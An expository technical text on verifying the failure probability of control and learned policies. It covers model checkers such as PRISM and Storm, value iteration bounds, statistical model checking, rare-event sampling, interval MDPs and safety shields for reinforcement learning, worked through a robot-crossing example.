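After a planner or learning algorithm produces a policy, a designer can compute its failure probability with a separate program, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM and Storm are two established model checkers. The designer supplies a model of the system and a property that the system should have.

A model in PRISM's language consists of variables and commands. Each command gives a condition, an action that is available when the condition holds, and the probability of each outcome. For the robot at the crossing, let s be 0 at the start, 1 in clear, 2 in narrow, 3 after a safe finish and 4 after a failure. The model then needs these four commands, plus two that keep the robot in place once the run is over:

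```
[cross]   s=0 -> 0.02:(s'=4) + 0.49:(s'=1) + 0.49:(s'=2);
[go]      s=1 -> 0.01:(s'=4) + 0.99:(s'=3);
[squeeze] s=2 -> 0.10:(s'=4) + 0.90:(s'=3);
[wait]    s=2 -> 1:(s'=3);
```

Here s' is the value of s after the action. The user writes the property in a formal notation for statements about runs. "Failure is reached with probability at most 0.05" becomes

P≤0.05(◇ failed),

where ◇ means "at some point in the run". Given a policy, the model checker returns yes or no. For the query P=?(◇ failed), it returns the probability itself. The answer to the first query is no for the squeezing policy and yes for the waiting policy.

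Another operator, U, means "until". The property P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A robot that never moves satisfies any limit on collisions but fails this property because it never reaches the goal.

### The reachability equations

With the policy fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Let x(s) be the reachability probability of failure from state s. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. In every other state,

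x(s) = Σ P(s,s′) · x(s′),

where P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. This is the formula for execution risk in another form. The immediate risk has no separate term because the sum includes the failure states, which have a value of 1.

Without a fixed policy, the model checker can compute the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any policy could have:

x_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · x_min(s′)

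x_max(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · x_max(s′).

For the robot, both values are 0.01 in clear. In narrow, the minimum is 0, from waiting, and the maximum is 0.10, from squeezing. The equations therefore give x_min = 0.0249 and x_max = 0.0739 at the start, which are the failure probabilities already found for the waiting and squeezing policies.

The minimum and maximum failure probabilities can show whether policies meet a safety limit before anyone has chosen one. Here, every policy meets a limit of 0.08 and none meets a limit of 0.02, but with a limit of 0.05 the designer has to check the particular policy. These extremes are also easier to find than the best policy under a chance constraint, which may have to choose actions at random. Each extreme is always attained by some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

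Without the rule that x is 0 where failure is impossible, the equations can have more than one solution. For a robot that has finished safely, the equation would be x(3) = x(3), which is true for any number. Setting x(3) to 1 would then give a consistent solution in which every state has a failure probability of 1. The true probabilities are the smallest solution. To find them, model checkers first search the graph of states for those that can't lead to failure and set x to 0 there.

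### Bounded and unbounded horizons

The operator ◇ has no time limit. Its bounded version, ◇≤k, counts only failures within k steps. To compute it, the model checker assigns 1 to the failure states and 0 to all others, then applies the equations k times. Under the squeezing policy, the initial state's value is 0.02 after one application and 0.0739 after two, where it stays because the run ends after two steps.

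The choice of horizon matters more for a system that keeps running. If the system has the same small risk of failure at every step, it is certain to fail eventually, so an unbounded query returns 1 and only a bounded one is informative. A short horizon can also favor actions that only postpone failure. For example, one action might fail immediately with probability 0.1, while another makes failure certain a step later. Over a one-step horizon, the second action appears safer because its failure probability is 0.

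### When value iteration stops too early

For an unbounded horizon, the usual method is value iteration, which applies the same equations repeatedly. The model checker typically stops when no value changes by more than a small ε, such as one millionth, but the values may not be close to the true probabilities at that point.

Suppose a parked robot has a one in two million chance of failing each second and the same chance of a technician collecting it safely. Otherwise it stays parked. Failure and collection are equally likely, so the robot eventually fails with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for this probability, and the first update raises it to 0.0000005. If the calculation is set to stop once an update changes the estimate by less than one millionth, it stops there and returns a probability a million times too low.

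*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports a milder case with PRISM and Storm. It uses a five-state MDP in which the maximum probability of reaching a certain state is 0.75. With ε set to 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. Neither setting guarantees an accurate result.

When the target states are failures, this error makes a policy look safer than it is, because the computed probabilities approach the true ones from below. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers gave only these lower bounds until about a decade earlier, when two groups independently found a sound stopping rule.

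Their method, interval iteration, adds a second calculation that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two results, so the model checker can stop when they are less than 2ε apart and report the midpoint. For the parked robot, the first update gives a range from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995, which is clearly too wide to stop at. Narrowing the range to two millionths takes about 13 million updates. In Quatmann and Katoen's five-state example, interval iteration took roughly 300,000.

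The upper calculation can also get stuck above the true value. Suppose a robot can drive back and forth forever between two safe rooms, and the model checker is computing the maximum failure probability. Both rooms start with an upper value of 1 and keep it, because the robot can always move to the other room, whose value is also 1. Model checkers avoid this by merging such groups of states, called end components, into one state before the calculation starts.

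Quatmann and Katoen found a way to work out bounds on both sides during the calculation, so the model checker doesn't need any to start with. After k steps, a run has failed, become certain never to fail, or remains undecided. Let x_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s, and y_k(s) the probability of still being undecided. The ratio

x_k(s) / (1 − y_k(s))

is the share of failures among the runs that were decided. Quatmann and Katoen prove that the eventual failure probability from any undecided state lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios. The model checker then adds the failures so far to the undecided runs multiplied by each bound. The parked robot has only one undecided state, with a ratio of 0.0000005/0.000001 = 0.5, so both bounds equal the true value after one update. On 130 test problems, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration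 on average.

### Answers that another program can check

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the software has a bug or rounds numbers badly. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model checker produce a certificate that a simpler program can check without repeating the whole calculation.

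For an upper bound, the certificate is a list with one claimed risk for each state. The checking program applies the reachability equations to the list once. If no value goes up, every claimed risk is at least as high as the true one. This holds because further applications would never raise a value, so the list would converge to a solution of the equations, and the true risks are the smallest solution.

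Suppose someone claims that no policy for the robot at the crossing has a risk above 0.08, and lists 0.08 for the start, 0.01 for clear and 0.10 for narrow. The equations give 0.0739 for the start, so the claim holds. A claim of 0.07 would fail the check, because 0.0739 is higher. The bad result for the parked robot would also fail, because applying the equations once nearly doubles it.

To prove a lower bound, the certificate must also give, for each state with a positive claimed risk, a finite number of steps in which failure can occur. Otherwise, it could assign a failure probability of 1 to a robot that has finished safely, because the equation x(3) = x(3) holds for any value. The step requirement rules out this error because the finished robot cannot fail in any number of steps.

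Chatterjee and colleagues proved the theory correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and used it to generate a verified checker that calculates with exact fractions. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors. Always rounding the lower values down and the upper values up produced fewer. Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems within 15 minutes each, using an exact method and an improved version of interval iteration.

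Generating a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out for models with more than ten million. The verified program took a few seconds to check a certificate for 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds for a million. The step that turns a PRISM description into a list of states and transitions remains unverified, and checking a certificate cannot detect wrong probabilities entered by the user.

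### Conditioning on a run that ends safely

A model checker can also answer questions about only those runs that meet a condition. Under the squeezing policy, how likely is it that a robot went through narrow, given that its run ended safely? For a Markov chain, the answer is a ratio of two reachability probabilities:

P(narrow and safe) / P(safe) = 0.441 / 0.9261 = 0.476.

For a robot that has just survived the crossing, the probability of being in narrow is 0.49/0.98 = 0.50. The first figure is lower because it is also conditional on surviving the rest of the run, and more robots fail in narrow than in clear.

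Baier and colleagues published a construction in 2014 that turns this into an ordinary reachability question. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, describe it as a form of rejection sampling, in which one throws away the runs that don't meet the condition and tries again. Whenever a transition leads to a state from which the condition can no longer hold, the construction sends it back to the start instead. Here, a robot that crashes begins again, and it repeats this until it finishes safely. Let q be the probability that it finishes through narrow. Each attempt does so with probability 0.441 and crashes with probability 0.0739, so

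q = 0.441 + 0.0739q,

which gives q = 0.476 again.

The ratio is enough for a Markov chain, but the construction is useful for an MDP, where the policy affects both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose we want to maximize the share of safe runs that went through clear. The probability of a safe run through clear is 0.4851 under either policy, so the share is 0.4851/0.9261 = 0.524 for squeezing and 0.4851/0.9751 = 0.497 for waiting. Maximizing the numerator and denominator separately would give 0.497, the lower of the two shares.

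The drawback of the reset construction is that it adds loops back to the start, and value iteration handles these badly. Češka and colleagues avoid them by guessing an answer λ and checking whether any policy achieves

P(clear and safe) − λ · P(safe) ≥ 0.

If any policy scores zero or more, the true maximum is at least λ. With λ = 0.5, squeezing scores 0.022, so the maximum is at least 0.5. With λ = 0.75, both policies score below zero, so the maximum is less than 0.75. Each guess halves the range, and at most 20 guesses find the maximum to within a millionth. The search can often stop sooner. Squeezing scores highest at both 0.5 and 0.75, so it is the best policy for every λ in between, and the model checker can calculate its ratio directly.

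Češka and colleagues compared the two methods on 318 test problems. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the reset construction gave wrong answers on 171 of them, while their method was always right. Their method, which they have added to Storm, also speeds up the monitors described earlier, which estimate the risk of a hidden state from a trace of observations. For traces of 250 steps, the average time fell from 1.4–21.7 seconds, depending on the model, to 0.1–0.9 seconds.

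*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) shows that the reset construction doesn't work for average rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each crossing. Every safe run has exactly one crossing, so the average over safe runs is 1. But after a reset, the robot crosses again and earns another 1, which raises the average to 1.08.

A probability conditioned on a whole safe run is suited to looking back at the logs of robots that returned to see which way they went. It doesn't measure the risk ahead, because a robot that has just crossed may still fail to return. That robot's remaining risk is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.055, but using the shares among safe runs would give 0.053.

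The error is small here only because squeezing usually succeeds. If squeezing failed 99% of the time, half of the robots that survived the crossing would still enter narrow, but only 1% of safe runs would have gone through it. The true remaining risk for robots that survived the crossing would be 0.50, but calculating it from the shares among safe runs would give 0.02. Safe runs underrepresent dangerous routes because fewer robots survive them. A safe belief avoids this mistake because it conditions only on survival so far.

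### Checking a neural network's policy

To verify a neural network's policy, a model checker needs only the network's action in each state that the policy can reach, so it doesn't have to analyze the inside of the network. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, begins at the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that the action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. Storm then computes the probability of failure in the resulting Markov chain.

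In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a limited budget. Each bridge has a condition from 0 to 9, and a run fails if any bridge reaches 0. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds.

The policy's failure probability was 3.55%, which would meet a 5% limit, but the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero. Gross made up some of the deterioration rates, so these figures describe the model, not real bridges.

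Each check gives an exact figure for the model, so it can detect the effect of even a small change in a policy's behavior. Gross tested whether the network neglected the bridges near the end of the 20 years, since a collapse after that wouldn't count. When the network's input always indicated that the run was in its last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Reducing the ten condition levels of the first bridge to three, however, hardly changed the result.

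A second study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), had language models write the weights of small networks without training them, and used Storm to check the resulting policies. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of states where its action was wrong. This raised the accuracy to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. Given Storm's result, the language model fixed the problem in one round.

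A network's accuracy in individual states is a poor guide to the failure probability of its whole policy. The network can be wrong in many states that the policy never reaches without affecting the outcome, but one wrong action in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail.

A successful check covers only the property that the user specified. Six of the taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on a version with three jobs, four still always succeeded, but the other two never completed the third job. The two-job check had not covered what they would do after the second job.

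These models are small. The largest taxi model had 16,496 states, and its networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. COOL-MC also requires a finite set of states and a policy that depends only on the current one. Vulcan's policies depend on the whole history, so each history would have to count as a state. For systems with continuous states, the tool MOSAIC builds an approximate MDP and checks it with PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies PRISM to networks that generate sequences one item at a time. It expands the possible sequences into a Markov chain, cuts off the unlikely ones, and bounds the resulting error.

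Recurrent networks are even harder to verify because they carry a memory from step to step, and an exact check would have to cover every memory state the network could reach. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as requiring too much computation and instead estimates the probability of a violation by sampling.

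## Failure estimates from sampled runs and learned models

Calculating the failure probability exactly requires knowing every transition probability and visiting every state the policy can reach. If there are too many states, a designer can instead simulate the policy many times and count the failures, a method called statistical model checking. The simulator only has to store the current run, so the policy can be a recurrent network or depend on the whole history. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them from recorded moves and calculate the highest failure probability that fits the data.

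### How many runs are enough

A policy with a failure probability of 0.001 completes n independent runs without a failure with probability 0.999^n, which drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995. A riskier policy is even less likely to complete that many runs without a failure. Therefore, 2,995 runs without a failure support a failure probability of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. The confidence describes the test, which a policy above the limit passes less than 5% of the time. *SMC-ES* (2026) relies on a theorem of the same form to verify control policies that were designed automatically.

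Estimating the failure probability takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of failed runs is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of runs k satisfies

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate a failure probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence, and about 1.84 million runs for ±0.001. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the failure probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. This interval needs at most 9,701 runs for a precision of ±0.01, and for a given number of runs it is much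 narrower when failures are rare.

The zero-failure test needs relatively few runs, but good policies often fail it. A policy with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A tester who sees one failure may be tempted to extend the test to 4,742 runs and allow that failure. A 4,742-run test that allows one failure is equally valid if the tester chooses it in advance. But extending the test only after seeing exactly one failure in the first 2,995 runs gives a policy at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

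The same mistake occurs in software that checks after every run whether the interval is narrow enough to stop. Some tools also use the textbook normal-distribution interval, which has zero width when no run has failed, as if the failure probability were known to be exactly 0. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of the ten that let the user set the precision in advance, only two used a method that guarantees the stated confidence.

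### Making rare failures common

A precision of ±0.001 is too coarse for a failure probability of one in a billion. *Safe Start* (2026) therefore measures error relative to the true probability, so an estimate of 0 counts as inaccurate however small that probability is. Plain simulation needs about 1/(p·e²) runs to estimate a small probability p with a relative standard error of e, which is 100 billion runs for p = 10⁻⁹ and e = 10%.

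Importance sampling, which Janson and colleagues used for planned paths, also works for policies. The weight that corrects for the altered probabilities q is the product, over all steps of the run, of each step's original probability divided by its altered one.

Suppose a rover fails only if its main brake jams and then its backup does too, each with probability 0.001. The failure probability is one in a million, and plain simulation needs 100 million runs to estimate it with a 10% error. If the simulator raises both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 to correct for the change. The average over all runs, counting successes as zero, is still 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million, but 300 runs are enough for a 10% error.

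The best possible choice of q multiplies the probability of each next state by the execution risk from there, counting a failure as 1, and divides by the current execution risk. Under the squeezing policy, the simulated robot would crash while crossing with probability 0.02/0.0739 = 0.27, reach clear with probability 0.07 and reach narrow with probability 0.66, and it would always crash in clear or narrow. Every run would fail with a weight of exactly 0.0739, so a single run would give the right answer. But building this simulator requires the execution risk at the start, which is what the tester is trying to find, so in practice testers have to approximate the simulator.

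Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and reuses partial runs that have come close to failure. The designer chooses an importance function, which scores each state, and divides the scores into levels. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), a higher score should suggest a higher chance of reaching the rare event from that state. In the version that *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes, the simulator saves its complete state whenever a run reaches the next level, and starts the next batch of runs from those saved states. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that got through each level.

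For example, a failure with probability one in a million might have six levels, with a run having a 0.1 probability of passing each one. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative standard error is about 23% if the runs at each level are independent. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs to match that error, compared with these 6,000 partial runs.

The savings depend on the spacing of the levels, because few runs reach the next level if it is too far away. Adaptive multilevel splitting, one of the variants in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), sets each level during the simulation so that a fixed fraction of the runs reaches it. No choice of levels helps with a failure that happens in one jump, like the robot's crash while crossing, because there are no intermediate states to save.

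### Routes to failure that the sample misses

Suppose the rover's battery can also catch fire, with probability one in a million, and the tester does not change that probability. The true failure probability is then about two in a million. But 300 runs will almost certainly include no fire, so the estimate stays near one in a million, and nothing in the sample shows that it is wrong.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance, such as a push or a sensor error, from the system's current state. Runs that nearly failed also counted in part during training, so the network could learn before it had seen many failures. They compared this method with plain simulation and with a cross-entropy method whose disturbance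 distributions did not depend on the state. The table gives the average relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| System | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

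The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half. Its estimates hardly varied between trials, so repeating the test would not have exposed the error. The reference value for the pendulum came from ten million plain runs with only about 200 failures, so its standard error is about 7%. The 6% in the table may therefore be mostly error in the reference value.

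In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language model outputs, where the rare event is a sequence of random word choices. They adjusted a copy of the model until the event was common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and then reweighted the copy's outputs. Most of their test events were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in a text of up to 50 tokens. These events are not failures in themselves, but their true probabilities, as low as 10⁻⁹, can be calculated separately.

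For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method used on average less than 1/800 of the computation that plain simulation needed, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check whether a policy meets a limit when its failure probability is close to that limit.

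The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. For four of the five such events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. Yang and colleagues also warn that evenly spread weights in a sample don't prove that the copy covers every route to the event. Training relies on a score that should rise as the event gets more likely, and the penalty can't recover routes that the score doesn't reflect.

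### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Simulation needs a simulator with the right probabilities. If the designer has only records of what happened after each action, the records can supply a range for each transition probability. An MDP with such ranges is an interval MDP. For a fixed policy, its worst-case failure probability satisfies

x(s) = max over p in 𝒫(s) of Σ p(s′) · x(s′),

where 𝒫(s) contains every set of next-state probabilities that stays within the ranges and adds up to 1. These are the reachability equations again, with the least favorable probabilities chosen in each state.

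Suppose engineers know all the robot's risks except that of squeezing. They test 1,000 squeezes and see 100 crashes. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the immediate risk r is 0.082 to 0.120. The squeezing policy fails with probability

0.0249 + 0.49r,

which is between 0.065 and 0.084. The single best estimate, 0.0739, meets a limit of 0.08, but the worst case does not. With 400 crashes in 4,000 tests, the upper end of the interval would fall to 0.110 and the bound on the run to 0.079, and the policy would pass.

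Uncertainty about the route raises the bound. If the probability of reaching narrow could be between 0.45 and 0.53, and the probabilities of reaching narrow and clear sum to 0.98, the worst case is 0.53 for narrow and 0.45 for clear. With the first set of tests, the bound rises to 0.088.

The bound holds only if every interval contains its true probability. With 1,000 unknown transitions, Boole's inequality guarantees at least 95% confidence overall if each interval has 99.995% confidence. Under Hoeffding's inequality, these intervals are only about 70% wider than 95% intervals.

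If the bound is too loose, people usually collect more data and recalculate. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most existing methods reuse the full confidence level each time, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Each recalculation is another chance for the bound to be wrong. They instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that together all contain the true value with the stated probability, however long data collection continues. Combined with other improvements, this reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average.

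Some prior knowledge of the possible transitions is still necessary. If a coin has landed tails a million times, its chance of heads may be zero or just tiny. If it is tossed forever, the probability that it eventually lands heads is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and no finite run of tails can rule out either case. A designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

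### Shields built from data

A shield can use the same worst-case calculation to block risky actions while an agent is still learning. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that tracks the agent's allowance, which is the failure probability it may still use. For each action, the agent assigns an allowance to every possible next state. The average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

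For the robot, a limit of 0.08 leaves an allowance of up to 0.1124 in narrow, as calculated earlier. After the 1,000 tests, the worst-case risk of squeezing is 0.120, so the shield would not let the robot squeeze on every visit to narrow. The robot could still squeeze on about 93% of visits and wait on the rest.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits meets the limit. Their method needs a simulator in which any action can be tried in any state, and it assumes either a known set of possible transitions or a known minimum probability. They tested it on two versions each of a video-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action.

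With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Where a shield existed, it kept the agent within the limit in the tests, and rewards rose toward those of a shield with the true model as the samples increased. With a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, the agent often earned higher rewards but frequently broke the limit when data were scarce. For strict limits, the tests are weak evidence compared with the proof, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes and four of the six tasks required just a 50% probability of safety.

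*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has no such simulator and must collect its data while it learns. The researchers assume that the possible transitions are known and that the environment doesn't change. Every 1,000 episodes, they update the estimated transition probabilities and recompute the shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

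A strict shield can prevent the agent from ever learning that an untried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which allows some danger during training. Their default intervals have no statistical guarantee. They also tested intervals that do, but the formula divides the permitted error among the transitions and not among the updates, so the stated confidence applies to each update separately.

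The experiments ran each setting 100 times in five simulated environments and used PRISM to calculate the final policies' failure probabilities. In one environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Its policy failed with probability 0.401 without a shield and never failed with the default shield. In another, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, and the shield reduced the failure probability from 0.992 to about 0.04.

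These results depended on the length of the shield's lookahead. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and failed as often as it did without a shield. Near the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from six steps to 200 reduced the agent's failure probability from 0.471 to 0.015, but also reduced its average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so it doesn't limit the failure probability of the whole run.

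Assuming the worst case within each interval did not always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft task, the default policy failed with probability 0.083. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and collects most of its data there, which narrows the intervals for that route. The shield then keeps the agent on it because less explored alternatives look riskier, even if they are safer. A shield that assumed the best case within each interval let the agent explore more.

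### When the world or the policy changes

More data reduces sampling error but can't correct for testing under the wrong conditions. If engineers test the squeeze only on a dry floor, but its risk rises to 0.20 on a wet one, the squeezing policy fails on the wet floor with probability 0.123, far above the interval from the dry tests. Delecki and colleagues' estimates likewise depend on the assumed distribution of disturbances, which designers typically take from real-world data or expert judgment.

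Small errors in a model also accumulate over a run. If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most η at each step, its failure probability over n steps can be off by as much as nη. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a bound of this kind to calculate how much reward their shield may lose. With η = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the error can reach 0.1, which exceeds the robot's limit.

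A failure count applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so thousands of runs in which the robot waits can't be used to estimate the risk of squeezing. An interval MDP can evaluate a new policy from old data while accounting for gaps in that data. If the data include no attempts to squeeze, the interval for that risk is 0 to 1, and the bound on the squeezing policy's failure probability is 0.515.

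Retraining a policy until it passes also weakens the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and releases the first to complete 2,995 runs without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5% across all 20, each version would need 5,989 runs without a failure. The robust shield avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every policy it permits, so the agent can keep learning without a new test as long as the environment stays the same.

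## Shields that block risky actions

While the agent is running, a shield either allows each proposed action or replaces it with a safer one. This can limit the risk of an untested policy, or of one that is still changing as the agent learns. But the shield can use only the history so far, which doesn't include what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

### Shields that allow no path to failure

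*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents the classical version, in which the permitted risk is zero. The shield treats the environment as an opponent that may produce any outcome possible in the model, however unlikely. Before the run, a program finds the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever against this opponent. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in these states.

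Their example is a water tank that holds up to 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. At 94 liters, opening it could fill the tank before the valve can be closed again, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters.

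A classical shield needs only a rough model of what can happen, without probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it prevents every failure as long as the model includes everything the environment can do. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only when the model can't rule out a later failure.

The designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of allowed actions, or after it, where it corrects the agent's choice. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. Either way, removing the shield after training may be unsafe, because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to agents whose observations arrive late, and tests classical and probabilistic shields in a driving simulator.

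No classical shield exists for the robot at the crossing, because its only first action is to cross, and crossing can fail. Heck and colleagues therefore use a generalized shield, which allows only actions that keep the failure probability at the minimum any policy can achieve. This shield makes the robot wait in narrow, even under a limit of 0.08, which the squeezing policy would meet.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

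Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a shield that accepts some risk. It scores each action by the failure probability that would result if the agent took the action and then behaved as safely as possible. It allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0, everything passes. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

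Jansen and colleagues tested this on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and must avoid ghosts. The shield could ignore which dots were left, because they don't affect the danger. This reduced one version of the game from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The table shows the share of games the agent won during 300 games of training.

| Map | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
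|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

On the largest map, the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340, but it could not always keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Jansen and colleagues explain that it looked only ten steps ahead, which was too short to prevent this. Another possible reason is that they calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent. The lowest risk from each ghost assumes the player takes the best escape from that ghost alone, which may lead straight to another.

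In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

The rule works badly when the safest action has no risk, because the shield then blocks every action with a positive risk unless δ is exactly 0. It would therefore always make the robot wait in narrow, too. Heck and colleagues also consider an additive version, which compares the difference between the two risks, rather than their ratio, with a threshold.

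### Small increases that add up

Neither version limits the failure probability of the whole run. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may still lead to failure with high probability, because each action is tested as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, whatever the agent has just done.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take a shortcut, which fails with probability 0.1, or a detour, which is safe. The third step is unavoidable and also fails with probability 0.1. An agent that takes both detours has a total risk of 0.1. With one shortcut the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and with two shortcuts it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

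At the first step, the shield compares a risk of 0.19 for the shortcut with 0.1 for the detour. The comparison is the same at the second step, because the danger of the first shortcut has passed. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts. If there were ten optional shortcuts before the last step, the shield would allow each of them, and an agent that took them all would fail with probability 0.69.

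Under a limit of 0.2, the agent may take either shortcut but not both, so a shield has to remember what happened at the first step. (Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a limit of 0.1, but with these probabilities only the two detours meet that limit.)

Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which scores each action by assuming the agent will act as dangerously as possible afterwards. If the shield allows only actions whose worst-case risk is within the limit, the run is safe. In the example with a limit of 0.2, this rule blocks the first shortcut, whose worst case is 0.271, and then lets the agent choose freely at the second step. But with a limit of 0.15, the shield would block every action at the start, because even the first detour has a worst case of 0.19. It would do so even though taking both detours is well within the limit.

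### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

A classical shield prevents all failures and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit on failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with policies that already meet it.

The proof needs only five states. The agent moves from the start to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a green button, which ends the run safely, and a red button, which always causes a failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. The agent can press red in one of the rooms and still meet the limit, since it reaches that room only half the time, but pressing red in both rooms makes failure certain.

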